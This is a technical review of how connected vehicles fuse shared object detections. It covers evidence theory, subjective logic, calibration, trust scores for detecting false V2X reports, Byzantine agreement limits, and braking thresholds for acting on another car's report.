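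*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that camera-based detectors depend more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, while lidar-based ones depend more on speed and the pedestrian's attributes. A car with lidar is therefore probably a better check on a camera than a second car with a camera. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that using different sensor principles can reduce common causes of failure but not eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives an example of such a cause: software that freezes or delays the data before it is merged.

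### Evidence theory

A probability of 0.5 can mean that Car 4 has no information about the crosswalk, or that two equally reliable cars contradict each other. Antonopoulos and colleagues point out that both cases produce uncertain values in their grid. Another sensor could supply the missing information, but a contradiction means that at least one car has made a mistake.

Evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, keeps "unknown" apart from "no". Each report divides a total weight of 1 among "yes", "no" and "unknown". In *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020) apply this to roadside sensors. If a sensor has a clear view of a place but misses an object that others report there, a weight equal to the sensor's general reliability goes to "no" and the rest goes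 to "unknown". If something blocks the sensor's view, all the weight goes to "unknown".

Dempster's rule combines two reports by multiplying their weights. "Yes" with "yes", or "yes" with "unknown", counts as "yes". "Yes" with "no" is a contradiction, so the rule discards that product and scales up the rest. With y, n and u for the three weights:

K = y₁n₂ + n₁y₂

y = (y₁y₂ + y₁u₂ + u₁y₂) / (1 − K)

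n = (n₁n₂ + n₁u₂ + u₁n₂) / (1 − K)

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − K)

Suppose Car 1 detects a pedestrian on the crosswalk, Car 2 has a clear but distant view and detects nobody, and Car 3 is behind the van.

| | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Car 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Car 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cars 1 and 2 combined | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| All three combined | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

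The discarded weight K is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Car 3 has no effect. Geissler and colleagues turn a result like this into a single probability by adding half of "unknown" to "yes", which gives 0.75 here.

The method still depends on the receiver having correct information about which sensors have a clear view. Geissler and colleagues simulated an intersection with two lidars and put a mud splash on one of them. The software had no information about the mud, so when the dirty lidar missed an object, it counted the miss as evidence that the object was not there. This lowered the calculated probability that objects existed in the middle of the junction, even though the other lidar still detected them.

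Dempster's rule also assumes independent reports. Combining Car 1's report with a copy of itself raises "yes" from 0.8 to 0.96.

### Strong conflict

The best-known objection to the rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, and can be illustrated with two cars classifying the same object. Car 1 gives "pedestrian" a weight of 0.99 and "signpost" 0.01. Car 2 gives "cyclist" 0.99 and "signpost" 0.01. Neither leaves any weight for "unknown". The only class that both allow is "signpost", so the rule discards 99.99% of the weight. The result is that the object is certainly a signpost, even though both cars rated that very unlikely and reported a person whom Car 4 must not hit.

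I don't think this problem is unique to evidence theory, since multiplying the same numbers as probabilities also gives "signpost". The mistake is giving a class a weight of zero when the detector could be wrong. If each car moves 0.05 from the class it weights most heavily to "unknown", the combined weights are 0.48 for "pedestrian", 0.48 for "cyclist" and 0.01 for "signpost", with the rest on "unknown".

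Scaling up the remaining weights still hides how much the cars disagreed. A variant called the transferable belief model skips the scaling and keeps K as a separate number. A receiver using the ordinary rule can also store K and, when it is high, check whether it has matched reports of two different objects.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic is a related method that adds a base rate a, the probability of the statement before any evidence. An opinion consists of the three weights and the base rate, and its probability is:

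P = y + a × u

If all the weight is on "unknown" and somebody is on the crosswalk 5% of the time, the probability is 5%, not 50%. A receiver can also discount a sender it trusts less by moving weight from "yes" to "unknown" rather than to "no". *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes a rule in which a trust of 0.5 changes Car 1's weights from 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "unknown" to 0.4 and 0.6.

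Subjective logic offers several ways to combine opinions, depending on whether the sources are independent. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) compares them on three opinions with probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each less uncertain than the one before.

| Method | Yes | No | Unknown | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
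| Cumulative: adds up the evidence | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Averaging: averages the evidence | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weighted: averages, with more weight for confident sources | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Cumulative fusion suits independent sources. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) notes that it pushes uncertainty towards zero as opinions accumulate, which is wrong if the opinions repeat each other. Ten copies of Car 1's report would reduce "unknown" from 0.2 to 0.02. Both averaging methods leave it at 0.2, so they are safer for cars that run the same detector.

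Plain averaging has a different weakness, because it lets a car with no evidence change the result. At the crosswalk, if Car 4 averages Car 1's opinion with that of Car 3, which is behind the van and has no evidence, "yes" falls from 0.8 to 0.67. The weighted method leaves it at 0.8 because it gives no weight to a completely uncertain source. Of the four methods, only the weighted one ignores both copies and blocked views. It also gives the most weight to the most confident car, so it depends on that confidence being justified.

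### Does 90% mean 90%?

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the detections with a score of 0.8, for example, about 80% should be correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that neural object detectors are generally poorly calibrated, even in conditions like those they were trained in. They are often overconfident, partly because training keeps pushing the scores of correct answers towards 100% after the network has learned to classify nearly all its training images. The network makes more mistakes on new images, but its scores stay high.

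Engineers can correct the scores afterwards by running the detector on labelled images and fitting a curve from the stated confidence to the measured accuracy. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) / T

*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) found that its detector was slightly overconfident and that a temperature (T) of 1.3 worked best. For a yes-or-no score, this lowers 0.90 to 0.84, which reduces the odds from 9:1 to 5.4:1.

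Calibration matters more when cars share detections, because in standard late fusion an overconfident detector's box can displace a better one from another car. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework*, have each manufacturer calibrate its own detector on a public dataset, so that nobody has to reveal how a detector works. They use a more flexible curve, with a and b fitted separately for each detector:

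new score = 1 − (1 − scoreᵃ)ᵇ

They also changed the receiver to favour boxes that overlap with many other confident boxes. In their simulation, two to seven cars shared lidar detections. The table gives average precision at an overlap of 0.7. One car alone scored 60.2 on this measure.

| Detectors in the other cars | Standard late fusion | With calibration | With calibration and new box selection |
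|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different training | 69.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 |
| Different design | 72.3 | 77.6 | 78.4 |

Calibration therefore provided most of the gain. One widely used detector was underconfident, so without correction the receiver could discard that detector's good boxes in favour of worse ones. Average precision depends on the order of the scores, not their exact values, and calibrating a single detector hardly changes that order. The improvement shows that the scores became comparable between cars, but not that a receiver can safely use them as probabilities.

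Cooperation may make calibration harder. *V2X-QA* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about driving scenes from a vehicle's view, a roadside view or both. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was largest when it had both views, at 8.7 percentage points.

A correction fitted in clear weather can also fail in fog. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that calibration often fails when conditions change and is difficult to restore without labelled examples of the new conditions. Calibration also does not improve the detections themselves. In foggy test images described by *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear weather.

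A detector gives a score to each object it finds, but no score to an object it misses or to an area where it finds nothing, such as an empty crosswalk. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to calculate the probability that an area is empty from two detectors' scores. One correction reduced the average calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for areas of a fixed size, but when the researchers applied it to areas of other sizes, the error was about as large as without it. This is a problem for the European message standard, which uses this kind of confidence for perception regions of any size. A sender would do better to base this confidence on measured miss rates at each distance than on its detector's scores.

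### Keeping disagreement visible

When cars report only detections above a confidence threshold, much evidence never reaches the receiver. Suppose a pedestrian is at a certain spot on the road 5% of the time, and three cars each detect one there with a calibrated confidence of 40%. Each detection has raised the odds from 1/19 to 2/3, a factor of 12.7. If the cars' errors are independent, the combined probability is 99%. But if each car reports only objects above 50%, the receiver gets no report. *UECP* (2026) describes this loss of weak but consistent signals as one of two typical failures of merging by confidence. In the other, a single false detection with a high score outweighs all the other evidence.

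*UNCAP* (2025) accepts the second risk. Its cars calibrate their confidence, and the receiver adopts the least uncertain car's view of each object. The paper argues that the result is never worse than the best observer, but this is true only if the most confident car is also the most accurate. The method also gains nothing when two cars agree. *Hyper-V2X* (2026) estimates uncertainty for a shared overhead map and separates noise in the data from gaps in what the network has learned. More training data could reduce only the uncertainty from those gaps.

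Gupta, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *G-MARK*, go further and postpone the merging. Their system stores the scene as a knowledge graph, a network of linked records for cars, detections and objects that may exist. The links show which car made each detection and which detections support each object. The system links detections to the same object only if they are close together and of the same class, and it keeps unmatched ones as weak candidates. For each object, it also records which cars can see it, how uncertain it is, how much the detections disagree and how close it is to the receiving car's planned path. Small prediction programs then use whatever information their task requires.

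Gupta and colleagues tested this on roughly 31,000 questions about the recordings from two cars in Ohio. They compared it with V2V-GoT, a system based on a language model that also processes images. For the first three tasks, the table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. To count as correct in these tasks, an answer had to be within 0.5 m of the true position.

| Task | G-MARK | V2V-GoT |
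|---|---|---|
| Find objects that block the view (F1, higher is better) | 0.428 | 0.301 |
| Find hidden objects (F1, higher is better) | 0.494 | 0.440 |
| Find visible objects (F1, higher is better) | 0.586 | 0.525 |
| Choose speed and steering (error, lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| Predict the car's future path (average error, lower is better) | 2.71 m | 2.62 m |

G-MARK also needed 16 kilobytes per sample, compared with about 407 for V2V-GoT. Its reasoning took 10 to 33 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the object detection beforehand.

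To find out what the graph contributes, Gupta and colleagues replaced it with a plain list of objects. The score for hidden objects fell to 0.443 and the control error rose to 0.089, almost the same as V2V-GoT's results. This suggests that the graph's extra information accounts for its advantage over V2V-GoT on those two tasks. Removing only the record of which car saw what lowered the score further, to 0.396, and raised the error to 0.152. It would be odd for losing part of the graph to hurt more than losing all of it, but the prediction programs were not retrained for these tests, so they may have performed poorly just because an input was missing. None of the tests removed only the record of disagreement, so its value is still unclear.

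The confidence that G-MARK stores for each object is also not a probability, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. For detections with confidences c₁, c₂ and so on, it is:

c = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…

Four detections with a probability of 0.3 each combine to give 0.76, even if all four cars run the same detector and have mistaken the same reflection for a pedestrian. A car that has a clear view and detects nobody adds nothing to the calculation, so it cannot lower the figure. The graph records which cars should be able to see an object, and a receiver could use that to count a missing detection as "no" from Car 2, which should see the object, and as "unknown" from Car 3, which is not expected to.

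## False reports: faults, attacks and trust

A receiver can weigh conflicting reports correctly only if the senders transmit what their sensors found. If Car 3 reports a pedestrian that its sensors did not detect and states a confidence of 95%, the formulas for combining evidence give that report the same weight as a real detection with 95% confidence.

### Errors, faults and lies

A false report can be an honest error, as when Car 2's detector takes a reflection for a pedestrian. It can come from a fault, such as a misaligned lidar or a wrong satellite position, which shifts every object the car reports until somebody repairs it. Or someone can falsify the report on purpose. (Merging can also create ghost objects from honest data, but then no sender is at fault.)

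ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), a technical specification, defines misbehaviour as sending false or misleading information "either purposefully or unintendedly". Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, likewise define trust as a mixture of competence and integrity. A receiver can rarely tell whether a false report is deliberate, and either way it first responds by giving the sender's reports less weight. The difference matters later, because an attacker, unlike a faulty sensor, can study the checks and adapt to them.

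Lies may also look different from errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, found that most of a single car's detection errors in simulated scenes were more than 50 m away and that most were brief. An attacker would more likely pick an object close to the victim's path and keep up the lie, because tracking software ignores short gaps. One tracker they cite, running at 30 images a second, dropped an established object only after 60 consecutive missed detections, or two seconds.

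A report of an invented object can make a car brake unnecessarily, holding up traffic and risking a rear-end collision. In *CATS*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025) staged an attack in which a sender reported a phantom car running a red light. Hiding a real object is usually more dangerous. When Liu and colleagues removed an oncoming car from the obstacle list of a simulated car turning left, the two cars collided.

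With object reports, a sender that gives false information can't delete what other senders have reported. It can only leave an object out of its own reports, report the space as empty, or report the object in the wrong place. If Car 3 reports the pedestrian on the footpath instead of the road, it both hides a person on the road from Car 4 and adds a false one on the footpath.

### What a signature proves

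Each V2X sender has a secret private key and a certificate, in which an authority confirms the matching public key and lists the kinds of message the sender may send. The sender computes a signature from the message with its private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the message in transit, even by one digit of a pedestrian's position.

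A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of an authorised key signed exactly this message, but not that the reported pedestrian exists. Signatures keep out an outsider with a radio but, as Hallyburton and Pajic point out, they don't stop an insider who has valid keys. Storing the key in tamper-proof hardware, as Asavisanu and colleagues assume, doesn't solve this, because an owner who controls the car's software can have the hardware sign a false object list without extracting the key. Even an uncompromised Car 1 will sign a report that omits the pedestrian if somebody blinds its camera with a laser.

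What signatures do provide is evidence. A sender can't later deny a message that carries its signature, so an authority can investigate it.

### A threat assessment and the standards that followed

*V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) assessed the European service while it was still in draft. The paper describes 16 attacks and rates each by how easily someone could repeat it, how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to notice. The text lists two high risks, six medium and eight low, but the tables show one high, six medium and nine low.

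In the high-risk attack, a sender misstates what its sensors can do. For example, a sender whose sensors reach 100 m could claim a range of 200 m and report an object at 190 m, which a single receiver can't disprove. Ansari and colleagues suggested putting a car's sensor capabilities into its certificate so that it couldn't exaggerate them. Many of the low-risk attacks are physical. Someone could wheel a mannequin across the road, for example, but cars should avoid hitting a mannequin anyway.

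They rated false claims of empty space as only a medium risk and listed no defence as necessary, partly because the receiver would detect the false claim once it could see the place. That seems too lenient, because a car approaching a crosswalk hidden behind a van may not see the crosswalk until it is too late to stop.

The assessment also identified a gap in the draft standard on misbehaviour, which covered messages in which vehicles report their own position and messages that warn of hazards, but not Collective Perception Messages. ETSI had discussed those, and listed open issues, only in an annex to its *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection* (2020).

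Since then, standards bodies have mostly worked on how a vehicle reports a suspicious sender to an authority. ETSI published the first edition of its reporting standard in January 2023, followed by an *Interoperability tests specification* (2023) and *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024). In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a general report format and what reports on specific kinds of misbehaviour contain.

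ETSI's standard requires a report to include the suspicious messages with their signatures, so that the authority can check the accusation and nobody can frame a sender with made-up messages. The authority can then have the sender's certificate revoked. This process doesn't happen in real time, and the reporting vehicle doesn't wait for a decision.

The January 2026 edition has specific report formats for hazard warnings and for the European and American versions of vehicles' own status messages. It still has none for Collective Perception Messages, so the gap that Ansari and colleagues found in 2021 remains. According to ETSI, the European certificate policy also leaves its requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release.

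### Checking a report step by step

ETSI sorts checks into five classes by what the message conflicts with. Its examples concern other message types, but the classes also suit object reports:

| The report conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|
| Itself | A pedestrian moves at 20 m/s |
| Earlier messages from the same sender | A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s is suddenly 10 m farther on |
| The map or other local knowledge | A moving car is inside a building |
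| The receiver's own sensors | An object stands on a stretch of road that Car 4's lidar finds empty |
| Other senders' messages, or other types of message from the same sender | The pole has a clear view and reports an empty crosswalk |

Ansari and colleagues add a check on whether each object lies within the sender's stated sensor range.

To check motion, the receiver divides the distance between two reported positions by the time between them. If a pedestrian appears to move 6 m in 500 ms, the speed is 12 m/s, which is about as fast as the best sprinters. But the receiver has to allow for measurement errors. If each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.71 m. With reports 100 ms apart, noise alone can make a stationary person appear to move at 7 m/s.

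A careful attacker will pass this check by making the invented object move as a real one would. To catch this, the receiver has to compare what different vehicles detect at the same place. Redmill and Srinivasan, whose merging method was discussed earlier, do this in two stages. Every sender transmits its detected objects and the outline of the road area that its lidar finds free.

In the first stage, the receiver compares the senders in pairs. If their free areas don't overlap, it checks whether an object reported by one lies in the free area of the other. If the free areas overlap, it looks near the overlap for places that only one sender counts as free, and checks which sender reports an object there. If only one sender reports an object there, the receiver marks that sender as inconsistent. If both do, it matches their objects and then looks for any that remain unexplained.

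In the second stage, the receiver compares the reports with its own view, which the method assumes to be correct. If enough of a reported object lies in the receiver's free area, and the receiver has detected nothing nearby, it marks the sender as inconsistent.

These rules suit invented objects, the only kind of false report the method is meant to catch. When a car conceals a real object, the rules can lower trust in the wrong car. For example, if Car 1 reports the pedestrian and Car 3 falsely reports that the crosswalk is free, Car 1 loses trust in the first stage because it reported an object in the disputed space. Redmill and Srinivasan note that detecting concealment would require at least two honest vehicles with overlapping views.

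### How a trust score changes

One contradiction may be an honest error, so receivers usually keep a trust score for each sender. According to *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026), they can base it on past dealings with the sender, recommendations from others and the sender's general reputation. Redmill and Srinivasan use only the consistency checks. Every sender starts at 0.7, and the score changes as follows:

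after an inconsistent check: new score = α × score + (1 − α) × p × score

after a consistent check: new score = α × score + (1 − α) × min(score / p, 0.9)

Here p is a penalty factor below 1, and α determines how slowly the score changes. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.5, each inconsistent check multiplies the score by 0.9. A new sender then falls below a threshold of 0.5 after four inconsistent checks in a row, and below a threshold of 0.3 after nine. The receiver permanently ignores any sender whose score falls below the threshold.

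With the same values, a consistent check multiplies the score by 1.125 until it approaches the upper limit of 0.9. One inconsistent check followed by one consistent check multiplies the score by 0.9 × 1.125 ≈ 1.01. This product is at least 1 for any choice of p and α, so a sender whose reports fail every second check could keep its score indefinitely. In an annex on hazard warnings, ETSI recommends making the increase much smaller than the decrease, arguing that trust should be harder to build than to lose. That would remove this weakness, but honest cars with mediocre detectors would also lose trust faster.

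### The Ohio State experiments

Redmill and Srinivasan tested the checks in a driving simulator. In the first scenario, a car approaches a T-junction to turn left, with two honest connected cars nearby. A real car without a radio enters from the right, where the turning car can't see it. The attacker, parked out of everyone's sight, reports an invented car right behind the real one, then reports it moving into the turning car's path. The attacker also excludes the invented car and its shadow from the area it reports as free, to keep its messages consistent.

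With a trust threshold of 0.5, the receiver first found an inconsistency after 6.3 seconds, when the first honest car could see where the invented car was supposed to be. It excluded the attacker at about 7 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 10 m between detection and exclusion.

With a threshold of 0.3, the attacker went undetected for longer. The real car from the right blocked the first honest car's view for a while, so nobody contradicted the attacker and its trust score rose. The score fell again only when the second honest car entered the junction. Lower thresholds therefore reduced the detection rate, while thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6 gave similar results.

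Redmill and Srinivasan show the detection and false-alarm rates only in graphs. They describe the false alarms as "non-negligible" when the two honest cars' views overlapped, and suspect that the detector made mistakes in the busy junction. False alarms are a serious problem in a system that never readmits a sender.

In the second scenario, one sender is wrong about its own position and heading by a constant amount, but there is no invented object. When the position was off by less than 0.4 m in each direction and the heading by less than 10 degrees, the receiver usually didn't detect the error. In a run with position errors of 0.40 to 0.45 m and a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it flagged the sender, but only by comparing the reports with its own view. Comparing the two senders' reports with each other helped little, because the receiver didn't know whether either sender was right.

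An undetected position error of 0.4 m would often be tolerable, but heading errors are more worrying. If a pedestrian is 30 m from the sender, a heading error of 9 degrees shifts their reported position sideways by 4.7 m, from the footpath well into the road or the reverse. The researchers found that heading errors alone weren't enough to identify a bad sender, because the shifted boxes still partly overlapped the real ones. Their tests used vehicles, and a pedestrian's box is so small that it probably wouldn't overlap.

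### One lie among many correct reports

A single score per sender can also hide a false report among many correct ones. If Car 3 reports 20 objects correctly and invents one, it is right about 95% of the time, which is better than many honest cars. Liu and colleagues call this dilution, and their method, SABER, keeps a separate score for each pair of sender and object.

SABER first looks for contradictions that persist. For each combination, it adds up a running total that can't fall below zero:

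step after a contradiction = ln(p₁ / p₀)

step after an agreement = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the normal rate of contradictions for honest senders, and p₁ is a higher, suspicious rate. If p₀ is 5% and p₁ is 50%, a contradiction adds 2.30 and an agreement subtracts 0.64, so four agreements cancel an isolated error, while consecutive contradictions quickly add up. When the total passes a limit, SABER compares the sender's reports of that object with those of the other senders and calculates a trust score for that sender and object alone. The sender's overall trust can't be higher than its lowest such score.

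The researchers tested this on 688 simulated cases in which one of three to five vehicles lied about up to three objects. They compared it with MATE, Hallyburton and Pajic's method, which combines all of a sender's reports into one trust estimate. The table gives the results for object reports when the attacker lied about one object.

| Lie | Method | Attackers flagged | Honest senders flagged at the end of the attack | Senders flagged before the attack |
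|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% | 22.3% |
| Invented object | SABER | 100% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Concealed object | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% | 22.8% |
| Concealed object | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

MATE was hardly better than chance at detecting senders that invented objects. It gave an attacker a lower score than a randomly chosen honest sender in only 53% of comparisons, against 96% for SABER. This comparison uses no threshold, so a badly chosen one can't explain the result. Hallyburton and Pajic reported nearly 90% accuracy in detecting compromised senders, but their simulations also included attacks on many objects at once, which dilution hides less well.

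The method depended on excluding a sender's own reports from the evidence used to judge that sender. When Liu and colleagues included them and kept the same threshold, detection fell from 100% to zero for invented objects and from 90.3% to 5.5% for concealed ones. A different threshold could restore the detection rate, but only with more false alarms than the full method produced.

Even SABER's false-alarm rates are high for everyday traffic, where liars are presumably rare. Suppose one sender in 1,000 is lying about a concealed object. Among 100,000 senders, SABER would catch about 90 of the 100 liars but also flag about 1,500 honest senders, or about 17 for every liar caught. Ignoring a flagged sender for a few seconds may be reasonable, but revoking its certificate would not be.

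### Why agreement is not enough

In 1980, long before connected cars, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved a limit on how many faulty members a group can have and still be sure of reaching agreement. The problem became famous as the Byzantine generals problem, after a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. If messages are unsigned and up to m members may be faulty in any way, including lying, the honest members can be sure of agreeing only if the group has at least 3m + 1 members. Tolerating one faulty member therefore requires a group of at least four, and tolerating two requires at least seven.

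With only three cars, one that lies can make the two honest ones disagree. Suppose Car 1 tells Car 2 that a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, but tells Car 3 that nobody is. Cars 2 and 3 then tell each other what they heard. Car 2 has "pedestrian" from Car 1 and a message from Car 3 that Car 1 said "nobody". It would have the same messages if Car 1 were honest and Car 3 were lying, and in that case it should accept Car 1's report. Because Car 2 can't distinguish the two cases, it has to settle on "pedestrian". By the same reasoning, Car 3 has to settle on "nobody". With a fourth car, each of the three receivers can take the majority of the message it got from Car 1 and the two that the other receivers pass on, and the honest receivers always reach the same answer.

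This limit doesn't apply directly to V2X, because its messages carry signatures. Car 3 could forward the signed message it received, and Car 2 would have proof that Car 1 had signed two contradictory statements. If nobody can forge signatures and messages arrive within a known time, honest members can agree no matter how many others are faulty. V2X senders also broadcast, which makes it harder for them to tell two neighbours different things.

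More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that honest members adopt the same value, and that they adopt the sender's value if the sender is honest. It doesn't guarantee that the value is correct. If Car 1 is honest but mistakes the pedestrian for a signpost, a perfect agreement method makes every car adopt the same error. If all the cars are behind the van, they can agree that they detect nobody even though none of them is faulty. Hallyburton and Pajic criticise earlier methods based on Byzantine faults because those methods require perception without errors. Car 4 needs to know whether somebody is on the road, and it doesn't need the other cars' agreement for that.

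### Where the checks fail

Checking a report by comparison requires a second view of the same place. In another Ohio simulation, at a four-way intersection, the attacker was at first the only sender in range. Its trust score rose because nothing contradicted it, and fell only when an honest car came within range. The receiver still excluded the attacker in time. But sharing is valuable because one sender may see what no one else can, so receivers often can't check the reports they need most. Ansari and colleagues warn that leaving out repeated reports to save radio capacity makes this problem worse.

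A second view may not settle the matter. If one sender reports a pedestrian, an equally trusted sender reports an empty crosswalk and Car 4 can't see the crosswalk, Car 4 can't determine which report is wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method also misses attacks that last only one or two frames, and it doesn't cover a sender that hides an object by falsely reporting that the place is outside its view, because "unknown" doesn't contradict any other report.

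Colluding attackers can make an honest car look like the liar when reports are compared. If two lying cars and one honest car can see the crosswalk, the honest car is the one that disagrees with the rest. A single attacker might do this if its car held several valid certificates at once and could pose as several senders. SABER's tests included only one attacker per scene.

To protect privacy, cars use temporary identification numbers and certificates that change with them, both called pseudonyms. When a liar changes its pseudonym, a receiver that relies on its own records treats it as a new sender. In the Ohio system, a permanently excluded car would return under a new pseudonym with a score of 0.7. Starting all new senders at a low score would prevent this, but the receiver would then also ignore every honest car that it had just met or that had just changed its pseudonym.

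Asavisanu and colleagues give the long-term record to a central authority that knows which pseudonyms belong to which car. When a car receives a report, it votes for the sender if its own sensors confirm the report, votes against the sender if they contradict it, and doesn't vote if it can't see the place. The authority quickly suspends senders whose score drops too low, but bans them only after negative votes in separate periods. To make collusion harder, the authority limits how often a car can vote on the same sender and how many negative votes it can cast. In simulations of traffic in two cities, the system reduced the bad messages that cars accepted by a factor of 230 on average compared with other approaches, but it blocked about 4.2 times as many good ones.

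The drawback is that everyone has to trust the authority not to reconstruct people's journeys. ETSI avoids this by designing its reports so that the authority can't link a car's pseudonyms to its permanent identity. An investigator may have to ask another part of the system to make the link, which protects drivers but takes time. A roadside unit makes no journeys that need to be kept private, so it could keep the same identity for years, and cars could build a lasting record of how often its reports prove right.

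## Acting on another party's report

Even a sender with a long record of correct reports is sometimes wrong, and Car 4 often has to act before it can check. If Car 1 reports a pedestrian behind the van, Car 4 can brake or keep driving. The choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as how likely the report is to be correct, and hitting a pedestrian is far worse than braking unnecessarily.

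### When to brake

Let p be the probability of a hazard, B the cost of braking for nothing and M the cost of not braking for a real hazard. If braking prevents the harm completely, the expected costs are:

braking: (1 − p) × B

driving on: p × M

Braking is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × B, which means:

p > B / (B + M)

If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as needless braking, the limit is 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the limit falls to 0.1%. Only this ratio matters, so whoever sets the limit has to choose the ratio but doesn't have to express an injury in euros.

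Braking late may prevent only part of the harm. If it prevents a fraction r, the limit becomes B / (B + rM), or about 2% when r is one half. A car can also ease off instead of braking hard. Suppose easing off carries a penalty of 0.1 when there is no hazard and prevents half the harm when there is one, while hard braking carries a penalty of 1 when there is no hazard and prevents all the harm when there is one. With M at 99, Car 4 should then drive on below 0.2%, ease off between 0.2% and 1.8%, and brake hard above that.

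Sometimes the car has time to wait for more evidence. *CoSel* (2026), a paper on a driving system that uses messages from other cars, assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s². A car travelling at 14 m/s would then need about 20 m to stop. If Car 1 reports a pedestrian 45 m ahead of Car 4, Car 4 has about 1.75 seconds before it must brake hard, which is long enough for three more reports under ETSI's default rules for pedestrians. Car 4 can slow gently while it waits.

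### Why an all-clear needs more evidence than a warning

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the van on one approach in 1,000. A sender with a mediocre view reports a pedestrian 60% of the time when one is there and 5% of the time when nobody is. Its warning multiplies the odds that someone is there by 12, raising the probability from 0.1% to 1.2%. This is above a limit of 1%, so Car 4 should brake, even though about 83 such warnings are false for every true one.

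Suppose Car 4's own sensors detect something faint on the crosswalk, and the car puts the probability of a pedestrian at 50%. Two other cars, each right 90% of the time, report that nobody is there. If their errors are independent, the probability falls to 1.2%, which is still above the limit. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, as in the image classifiers discussed earlier, it falls only to 6.9%.

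At best, a single all-clear multiplies the odds that a pedestrian is present by the sender's miss rate. To lower the probability from 50% to 1%, the sender must miss no more than about one pedestrian in 100, including those it cannot see.

Acting on an all-clear is easier to justify where a pedestrian was already unlikely. If a pedestrian is on the crosswalk 5% of the time, one all-clear from a car with a full view and 90% accuracy lowers the probability to 0.6%, and Car 4 can drive on. If the van hides half of the crosswalk from that car, the probability falls only to 2.8%.

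These calculations assume that Car 4 knows each sender's error rates and that weak evidence reaches it. If a manufacturer programs its cars to report only detections above 50% confidence, Car 4 never receives their weaker detections, and with these costs a 50% threshold is far too high.

### Using reports only to add caution

Under one policy, shared reports may slow the car down but never speed it up. Car 4 drives as it would without a radio, except that a report may make it brake. It ignores every all-clear from another party, which in terms of Bayes' rule means assigning the all-clear a likelihood ratio of 1.

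Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CooperDrive*, describe a Toyota research system whose speed planning works this way. Its planner limits the car to a speed from which it can stop before the nearest conflict:

speed limit = √(2 × deceleration × distance)

If a car brakes at 3 m/s² and the nearest conflict is 40 m away, the limit is 56 km/h. If another car reports an object 15 m away, the limit falls to 34 km/h. Adding an object to the list can shorten the distance to the nearest conflict but cannot lengthen it.

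This guarantee has gaps. If merging moves one of the car's own detections farther away, the speed limit rises. The planner also shifts the car's path sideways to avoid shared objects, and a car that swerves around a ghost object may hit a real one.

The main objection to the policy is that it gives up much of the benefit. Suppose a child could step out from behind the van 5 m ahead of the car. With the reaction time and deceleration from *CoSel*, Car 4 can stop in time only if it passes at 22 km/h or less. A reliable all-clear would let it pass at 50 km/h and save about three seconds over 30 m. The policy therefore gives up time more than safety, but people may buy the radio mainly to save time.

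The policy also makes false braking more likely, because any sender can slow the car and no other sender can correct the mistake. Suppose one car sends the weak warning described above and the pole, with a clear view and 90% accuracy, reports an empty crosswalk. The combined probability that the crosswalk is occupied is only 0.13%. Car 4 could drive on if it used Bayes' rule, but under a strict caution-only policy it ignores the pole's report and brakes.

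A less strict version avoids this. An all-clear may cancel another party's warning, but it may not lower the probability below what Car 4 would have calculated without a radio. Car 4 can also ease off for a single unconfirmed warning and save hard braking for stronger evidence. Neither change eliminates false braking, so tests need to count it. *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the car avoids a collision, never brakes for an object that does not exist, and maintains at least 60% of its target speed.

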